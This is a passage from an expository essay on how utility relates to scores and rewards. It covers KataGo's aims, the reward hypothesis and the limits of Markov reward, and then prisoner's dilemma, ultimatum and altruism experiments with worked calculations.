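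The program stopped improving early, so it may have made some of its mistakes because margins are hard to learn from. The researchers also measured its strength by how often it won, although they hadn't trained it to maximise wins. A program could lose most of its games and still do well by its own utility function if it won the others by enough. But we would expect an agent that tries to maximise its margin and misjudges its chances to overreach and lose balanced positions.

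Programmers can also combine the two aims. As Pasqualini and colleagues explain, the program KataGo maximises a weighted sum of its chance of winning and the average of a nonlinear function of the margin. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and the margin adds a bonus of at most 0.1. The safe move then has an expected utility of at least 0.9 and the bold move at most 0.5. When two moves are almost equally likely to win, the program will choose the one that tends to win by more.

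A game's score can be useful as evidence about how to win, even to a program whose utility depends only on winning. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained KataGo to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board as well as the winner. A loss alone doesn't show which part of the position the program misjudged, but knowing who ended up with each point makes the mistake easier to find. Wu found that KataGo learned noticeably faster this way.

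### Adding up points along the way

Many games award points step by step and add them up. In *reinforcement learning*, programmers train artificial agents in a similar way. The agent receives a number called a reward after each step and learns to maximise its expected total reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of some reward.

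We can always turn a utility function over complete histories into a running total of points if the points for a step may depend on everything that came before. Each step gets the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) make this observation in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* but set it aside, because an agent would need a perfect memory of its past to calculate such points. The hypothesis is more interesting if the points for a step must depend on that step alone. Researchers call such a reward *Markov*.

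The economist Tjalling Koopmans studied a similar question in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960). Suppose Rosa plans an ice cream for every day from now on, and write x₁ for today's, x₂ for tomorrow's and so on. Koopmans's two main conditions are:

- *Separability*: her ranking of today's options doesn't depend on what she will have later, and her ranking of later sequences doesn't depend on what she has today.
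- *Stationarity*: if two plans start with the same ice cream, she ranks them as she would if she dropped the first day and moved everything else forward by one.

Rosa violates separability if she likes variety. If she meets both conditions, along with continuity and some technical ones, a utility function of the following form represents her preferences:

U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …)).

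To evaluate a plan, we need only know how good today is and how good the rest is. But V can combine these in many ways besides adding. To get a sum, Koopmans strengthened separability so that her ranking of the first two days together doesn't depend on the days after them. Then V is a discounted sum,

U = u(x₁) + α·u(x₂) + α²·u(x₃) + …,

where α is between 0 and 1 and makes later days count for less.

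Bowling and colleagues consider lotteries, which Koopmans did not. They find that a running total represents an agent's preferences over histories exactly when those preferences meet five conditions. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns the effect of adding a step before a history.

Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether Rosa gets jalapeño bubble-gum ice cream or vanilla, which she values less. One of the flavours requires an hour of queueing, and she chooses which one before the toss. She has the same chance of queueing either way, so she shouldn't care which she chooses if delays never reduce the value of what comes after them. If delays do reduce it, she should choose to queue for the vanilla, so that any delay affects the ice cream she values less.

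We can measure how much the delay matters by changing the odds. Write t·A for the history in which step t comes first and A follows. The condition requires that each step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any A and B,

[1/(1+γ), t·A; γ/(1+γ), B] ~ [1/(1+γ), t·B; γ/(1+γ), A].

If γ is 1, both lotteries are coin tosses. If γ is 1/2, the history with the delay has a probability of 2/3 in each lottery. Importantly, the same γ must work for every pair of histories.

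The proof is short. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility at 0. If we replace both lotteries with their expected utilities and multiply by 1 + γ(t), we get

u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)·u(A).

So the points for a step are the utility of that step on its own. Applying the formula to each step in turn shows that the utility of a history is the sum of its points, with later points discounted by the steps before them. A constant γ of 1 gives an ordinary total, and a smaller constant gives Koopmans's discounted sum.

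Lotteries are also why Bowling and colleagues don't need Koopmans's stronger form of separability. Suppose only that an agent prefers A to B exactly when she prefers t·A to t·B, which resembles stationarity. Then u(A) and u(t·A) give the same ranking of lotteries over what follows t. Utility functions that rank lotteries the same way can differ only by a positive multiple and a constant, so u(t·A) must again equal r(t) + γ(t)·u(A) for some numbers r(t) and γ(t). The only difference is that γ(t) might now be greater than 1.

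We have less freedom in choosing points than in choosing utilities. Adding 1 to the utility of every history doesn't change which histories a player prefers, but adding 1 to the points for every step favours longer histories. A chess player who received an extra point for each move would have a reason to delay checkmate.

### Goals that no running total expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give examples of simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but it doesn't matter which. The four acceptable *policies*, or rules for acting in each state, are always north, always south, always east and always west. No reward that depends only on the agent's position and its move can make these four policies better than all the others.

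Their other main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one of the states. Suppose it visits two ice cream counters in turn that each sell chocolate chip and vanilla, and must buy a different flavour at each. If it always buys vanilla at the second counter, it should buy chocolate chip at the first, so chocolate chip must earn more points there. But if it always buys chocolate chip at the second counter, it should buy vanilla at the first, so vanilla must earn more points there, and no assignment of points can meet both requirements.

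Bowling and colleagues show that this kind of task violates their fifth condition. A programmer can work around this by making the points depend on a record of what the agent bought last. A running total can then express the task, because each step now includes the relevant part of the past.

Abel and colleagues also describe tasks in which the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that we care about policies only for the histories they lead to. But an employer might prefer a guard who would refuse a bribe to one who would accept it, even if nobody ever offers one. I don't think this preference is confused. A utility function could represent it, but only if outcomes included what the guard would have done if offered a bribe, as well as what actually happened.

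Such tasks do not appear to be rare. Abel and colleagues chose sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express some of these sets but not all. The proportion they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that none does.

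Risk aversion can cause a similar problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is equally likely to be 1 or 2. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. An agent that dislikes variation enough will choose the opposite, so its best choice depends on what it received. A Markov reward can't express this preference unless the state includes the first number.

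In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study three classes of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and *modal* tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For each class, they work out exactly when a single Markov reward can express the task, and find that most tasks in the class cannot be expressed this way.

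Other researchers have changed the conditions to see what replaces the running total. If a taxi company considers speed only when two options are equally safe, its preferences violate continuity, as Helen's ranking of cars did. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that, without continuity, an agent may need several running totals in a fixed order of priority. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines the present with the value of the future, as Koopmans did, but lets the way of combining them depend on the whole history. It still requires that the agent never disagree with its future self about how to continue.

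Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing until we say how rewards combine and which preferences the result represents. The same sequence of rewards can serve different goals, since one agent might want the largest possible total and another to keep its total within a certain range.

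## Money payoffs and utilities in game theory experiments

Game theory is the study of decisions in which each person's result depends on what the others choose. Game theorists usually describe a small game with a table that has one cell for each combination of choices. Each cell contains a number for each player, called a *payoff*. Game theorists intend the payoff as the player's utility, even though it looks like a score, so it should already take account of everything she cares about, including what happens to the other players.

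The best-known example is the *prisoner's dilemma*. The police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a good deal in return for a confession. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* uses these payoffs, with Player 1's first:

| | Player 2 stays silent | Player 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays silent | 10, 10 | −9, 20 |
| Player 1 confesses | 20, −9 | 2, 2 |

Each player does better by confessing, whatever the other does, because 20 is more than 10 and 2 is more than −9. But if both confess, they get 2 each, and both would have preferred the 10 they would have got if both had stayed silent. In other versions of the game, theorists call the choice that helps the other player *cooperating* and the choice that exploits him *defecting*.

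The payoffs in the table already reflect how Player 1 feels about betraying his partner. If he minded doing it, his payoff for betrayal would be lower than 20. If he minded enough, it would fall below 10, and he would be playing a different game. This answers the common objection that a loyal player would stay silent.

### Adding concern for the other player

Experimenters can't hand out utilities, so they usually pay people money. Suppose Rosa and Sam play for the dollar amounts in the table, and Rosa cares about what Sam earns. Let her utility be her own earnings plus w times his.

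- If Sam cooperates, cooperating gives her 10 + 10w and defecting gives her 20 − 9w. Cooperating is better when w is above 10/19, or about 0.53.
- If Sam defects, cooperating gives her −9 + 20w and defecting gives her 2 + 2w. Cooperating is better when w is above 11/18, or about 0.61.

Rosa will defect if w is below 0.53 and cooperate if w is above 0.61, whatever she expects Sam to do. Between those values, she wants to do the same as Sam. If she thinks he is equally likely to cooperate or defect, she should cooperate when w is above about 0.57.

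Suppose w is 0.8 for both of them. Their utilities are then 18 each if both cooperate and 3.6 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 12.8 and the other gets 7. Cooperating is now better for each whatever the other does, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, although the sums of money haven't changed. The weight applies to Sam's dollars, not his utility, so we don't have to compare one person's utility with another's.

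Rosa might also care about what happens after the game. *The continued misuse of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a class in which a professor led the applause for a student who had won a game of this kind, while her seven classmates booed. The writer points out that the student had also taught everyone in the room not to trust her. If she cared about that, her payoff was different from her winnings.

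### Flood and Dresher's hundred rounds

The first experiment of this kind took place in January 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play what is now called the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists to follow.

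Flood and Dresher were testing whether people reach a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which neither player could have gained by choosing differently on his own. Their players were Armen Alchian of UCLA and John Williams of RAND. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the sums they played for in each round. In cents, with Alchian's first, they were:

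| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

If both players cared only about their own money, the only equilibrium was for both to defect in every round. Alchian would then have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. If they had always cooperated, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents.

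Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. We can combine these counts with the earnings to work out how often they cooperated together. Call that number n. Alchian cooperated alone in 68 − n rounds, losing a cent each time, and Williams cooperated alone in 78 − n rounds, when Alchian gained a cent. Alchian's total in cents was therefore

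n/2 − (68 − n) + (78 − n) = n/2 + 10.

Since he earned 40 cents, n is 60. The same calculation for Williams gives n/2 + 35 = 65, so n is again 60. Both men defected in only 14 rounds.

Flood and Dresher had the players write comments as they played. Williams saw the value of cooperating almost at once, while Alchian at first expected both of them to defect. After about ten rounds both were mostly cooperating, but Alchian still defected now and then, and Williams punished him by defecting in the next round. Williams called him a "shiftless individual" and an "opportunist".

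Yudkowsky's *fairness vs goodness* quotes Alchian's complaint that Williams "won't share". Alchian thought that they should end up with about the same amount. Yudkowsky sympathises with Williams, who was trying to keep them both at the outcome with the largest total.

Alchian's idea was workable. If he had defected once in every five rounds and Williams had let him, each set of five would have paid Alchian 4 × ½ + 1 = 3 cents and Williams 4 × 1 − 1 = 3 cents. Over the whole game they would have earned 60 cents each, which is more than either would have earned if both had always defected. It is also more than Alchian would have earned by always cooperating, so we can't tell from his defections whether he wanted equality or just more money.

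Flood and Dresher took the results as evidence against the hypothesis that players tend to choose equilibrium strategies. They preferred the principle that people split the difference. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) also applies this principle to bargaining over a used car.

John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, disagreed. He told them that their subjects had played "one large multimove game", not a hundred separate ones. In such a game, a strategy includes how a player reacts to the other's earlier moves. Nash suggested that each player might cooperate until the other defected and then defect for the rest of the game. He called this pair of strategies very nearly an equilibrium.

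Nash's strategies are nearly in equilibrium. If Williams follows Nash's strategy, Alchian can gain at most half a cent by departing from it, which he does by defecting in the last round. Williams can gain at most one cent in the same way. Each gain is 1% of what the player would earn by cooperating throughout.

Nash added that the strategies would be a true equilibrium if nobody knew when the game would end. Alchian would gain half a cent by defecting and lose half a cent in every later round, so he should cooperate if he always expects at least one more round on average. Williams would gain one cent and lose half a cent in every later round, so he needs to expect at least two more rounds. Two players who cared only about money could therefore have cooperated for most of the game. Nash was surprised that they had earned so little, and said that "one would have thought them more rational."

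The end of the game partly supports him. Both players cooperated in every round from 83 to 98, and Alchian defected in round 99. According to Stanford's account, both defected in round 100, but a reader who commented on Yudkowsky's post says Williams cooperated to the end.

### Making money stand in for utility

Alchian stood to earn 50 cents from a hundred rounds of perfect cooperation, so he may well have cared more about being treated fairly. To test a theory about utilities, experimenters need some reason to think that the money matters more to their subjects than anything else at stake.

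Vernon Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, described a method he called *induced value*. An experimenter gives subjects preferences over worthless objects by promising to exchange the objects for cash. Suppose the experimenter will pay Rosa $5 for her first token, $3 for a second and $1 for a third, and she can buy tokens at $2 each. She earns $3 from buying one, $4 from two and $3 from three, so she should buy two. The experimenter doesn't need to know how much she values money, because any utility function that increases with her earnings ranks buying two tokens first.

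The method depends on several conditions, which Smith set out more fully in 1982:

- Subjects always want more money.
- What they earn depends on what they choose, in a way they understand.
- The money outweighs other motives, such as boredom with the task or the fun of winning.
- Each subject knows only her own earnings, so she can't act on any concern about what the others get.

When subjects face risks, the first condition isn't enough, because Rosa might prefer a certain $4 to a 50% chance of $10. An experimenter can avoid this problem by paying her in lottery tickets, each of which adds one percentage point to her chance of winning a single fixed prize. If she maximises expected utility and cares only about whether she wins, her utility is proportional to the number of tickets. But she may also care about Sam's chance of winning.

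The last condition suits a market, where a buyer doesn't need to know what the goods are worth to anyone else. It is much harder to meet in the games that made experimenters worry about fairness. If Alchian and Williams had known only their own earnings, they couldn't have argued about who was getting more, but they also couldn't have seen that they were in a prisoner's dilemma. When people bargain over a known sum, every offer reveals what both of them would get.

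### What an ultimatum experiment tests

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze pioneered experiments with this game in 1982. Many proposers offer a sizable share, and many responders reject small ones.

Economists first interpreted these results as evidence against *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which requires players to choose rationally at every point the game could reach. A responder who wants only money will accept any positive amount, so a proposer who also wants only money should offer very little. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, argues that this conclusion was premature. He uses a small version in which the proposer can offer either half of $100 or just $10, and the responder may reject only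 the smaller offer. The standard prediction is that the proposer will offer $10 and the responder will accept. It depends on five assumptions:

1. The responder prefers $10 to nothing, even if the proposer gets $90.
2. The responder acts on her preferences.
3. The proposer knows both of these things, or thinks them likely enough.
4. The proposer prefers $90 for himself to an equal split.
5. The proposer acts on what he knows and prefers.

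If the proposer offers half, at least one assumption is false, but we don't know which. Only the second and fifth are about rationality. Weibull thinks the first is the most likely to be false. If the responder would rather both players got nothing than accept $10, and the proposer knows this, the theory predicts that the proposer will offer half. The game has three possible outcomes, and each player can rank them in six ways without ties, so the same rules and money payoffs are compatible with 36 different games.

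A generous offer doesn't show that the proposer is generous, either. If he cares only about his expected earnings and thinks the responder will reject $10 with probability r, he expects to earn $90 × (1 − r) by offering it. He should offer half if r is above 4/9.

The rejections are more informative, because the responder gives up money when no later move can hurt her. But the weight we gave to Sam's earnings can't explain them. Accepting is worth 10 + 90w to the responder, which is above zero if she cares even slightly about the proposer. She will reject only if w is below −1/9, so she would have to be willing to pay to make him poorer. Yet the same person might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, which requires a large positive weight.

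Some economists therefore replaced the weight with a dislike of unequal results. Suppose the responder loses α units of utility for each dollar the proposer is ahead. Accepting $10 is worth 10 − 80α, so she will reject it if α is above 1/8, but she will still accept half.

Weibull reports an experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues in which responders' rejections depended on what else the proposer could have offered. Their results suggest that more people would accept the $10 if the proposer's only alternative had been to keep everything. Each player's earnings are the same in both cases, so no utility function over earnings alone can represent this preference. Weibull concludes that we should define utilities over whole *plays*, meaning everything that happens from the first move to the last. He says the theory never required a player's payoff to "depend only on the material consequences".

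### Consistent givers

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether any concern people have for one another's earnings is consistent, using a task in which nobody could refuse an offer or retaliate. Each of 176 economics students divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner in eight decisions, or eleven in the last session. The tokens were worth different numbers of points to the two people, and the price of generosity changed from one decision to the next. The experimenters then chose one decision at random and paid both people for it at ten cents a point.

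GARP in the title stands for the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*. Roughly, if a person's choices show that she ranks A at least as high as B, she must not choose B when she could have had A with something to spare. Suppose Rosa has 40 tokens, each worth three points to her if she keeps it and one point to Sam if she gives it away. She keeps four, so she gets 12 points and he gets 36. In the next decision, each token is worth one point to her or three to Sam. She keeps 36, so she gets 36 points and he gets 12.

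In the first decision she could have kept 12 tokens, for 36 points to herself and 28 to Sam. That is better for Sam than her second choice and no worse for her. In the second decision she could have kept 28, for 28 points to herself and 36 to Sam, which is better for her than her first choice and no worse for Sam. If she likes points for either of them, her choices form a cycle:

(12, 36) ≽ (36, 28) ≻ (36, 12) ≽ (28, 36) ≻ (12, 36).

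Only 18 of the 176 students violated any of the consistency conditions that Andreoni and Miller checked, and only three did so by more than a small margin. The conditions were not easy to satisfy by chance, since a computer choosing at random violated them 78% of the time with eight decisions and 95% of the time with eleven.

Andreoni and Miller concluded that altruism is rational, meaning that a utility function can describe it. This is a real finding because they fixed the outcomes in advance as pairs of earnings. If they had labelled every outcome with its menu, as in the relabelling proof, the computer would have passed too.

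The utility functions differed a great deal. Some 43% of the students fitted one of three simple types exactly. Here are their numbers, with the points each type would choose for self and partner when dividing 40 tokens:

| Type | Utility | Students who fit exactly | Token worth 3 kept, 1 given | Token worth 1 kept, 3 given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own earnings | 40 | 120, 0 | 40, 0 |
| Equal shares | The smaller of the two earnings | 25 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
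| Largest total | The sum of the earnings | 11 | 120, 0 | 0, 120 |

When Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest type, 47% of the students were more or less selfish, 30% favoured equal shares and 22% favoured the largest total. The positions Alchian and Williams took resemble the last two preferences. An experimenter who looked only at the first kind of division couldn't tell a student who wanted the largest total from a selfish one, because both would keep everything.

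Andreoni and Miller also looked for preferences that might lead a responder to reject an offer. They gave 34 of the students fixed divisions of points and asked them to set the value of each point, from nothing to ten cents. For example, a student with 10 points whose partner had 130 could let them earn $1 and $13, or reduce the value to six cents so that they earned 60 cents and $7.80. Eight students reduced the value at least once, mostly when they were behind, though only one ever reduced it to nothing. Their partners hadn't proposed the division, so these students weren't punishing anybody for a mean offer. Some people evidently dislike being behind enough to give up money to narrow the gap.

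### Whether any choice could refute the theory

If utilities can depend on fairness, envy and what the other player might have done, it can seem that we will never find anyone who violates the theory. Suppose an economist infers utilities from choices. If Rosa cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma played for money, he can assign her utilities that make cooperating her best choice and say that she was never in a prisoner's dilemma. No experiment could then refute the claim that rational players defect in a prisoner's dilemma, because he would count anyone who cooperated as playing a different game.

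This objection is sound against an economist who fills in the payoffs after seeing Rosa's choice. He also can't learn as much from that choice as he supposes, because Rosa chooses only her own move and the outcome depends on Sam's as well. If she cooperates, w might be above 0.61, or it might be 0.55 and she expects Sam to cooperate, or she might have misread the table.

The usual reply is that we can measure someone's preferences in one task and use them to predict her choices in another. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee did this for gambles in 1951. As Roth recounts, they offered people simple bets for real money, worked out a utility function for each person from the bets she accepted, and then predicted her choices among more complicated bets. They reported that the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped" but were in the right general direction.

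We could treat the prisoner's dilemma the same way. Suppose we first find that Rosa will give up a dollar if Sam gets at least $1.50. Her weight on his earnings is then 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Since this is above 0.61, we can predict she will cooperate in the dollar version of the game, whatever she expects Sam to do. If she defects, we were wrong about her preferences or her rationality.

Andreoni and Miller made a similar prediction for one of their earlier experiments, in which people played 200 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with randomly assigned partners. Given the sums at stake, the 11 students who exactly maximised the total would cooperate, those who came close would be indifferent, and everyone else would defect. The predicted cooperation rate was therefore between 6% and 22%, and the actual rate had been 20%. This is encouraging, but the range is wide and the two experiments used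 different people. The predicted overall rate could be right even if the wrong people were cooperating. Testing the same people on both tasks would be stricter.

If a prediction fails, a defender of the theory can say that Rosa's preferences differ between the tasks. She may be happy to give Sam money when he has no say, but hate to let him take advantage of her. The responders' behavior in Falk's experiment suggests that such explanations are sometimes correct. But the more of the situation we include in the outcome, the less we can learn about Rosa's preferences in one task from her choices in another. If she cares about every detail of how a game unfolds, we can measure her preferences only by asking about that game.

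Weibull proposes that, before anyone plays, the experimenter ask each subject to rank all the ways the game could go. The experimenter then shows the subjects each other's rankings and lets them revise their own, repeating this until nobody wants to change anything. The experimenter knows what game the subjects are in and what the theory predicts only after this process ends. The rankings come from what subjects say rather than from their moves, so the moves can still contradict them.

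The procedure may not reveal subjects' true rankings, because subjects who know they will play afterwards may lie to influence their opponents. A responder who would accept $10, for example, has a reason to say she wouldn't. The rankings may also depend on each other. If Rosa and Sam each want to be generous only to a generous partner, they could settle on two generous rankings or two selfish ones, so the same rules could produce two different games. Weibull also imagines a younger sibling who wants the same preferences as the older one, while the older one wants theirs to differ. Their rankings would never settle, so there would be no game for the theory to describe.

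Some experiments test rationality without measuring concern for others. Weibull describes one in which Eric Johnson and colleagues used software to record what people looked at while bargaining over several rounds. Many never looked at the later rounds before making their first decisions, so they can't have been reasoning backwards from the end, whatever their preferences were.

*Facing the Grim Truth* instead replaces the other person with a computer. Its subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, knowing that the computer would follow the strategy Nash described and cooperate until the subject defected, then defect for good. A computer has no earnings to care about and can't be treated unfairly. Yet some subjects went back to cooperating after defecting, which could only lose them money. Unless they enjoyed cooperating for its own sake, they were making a mistake.
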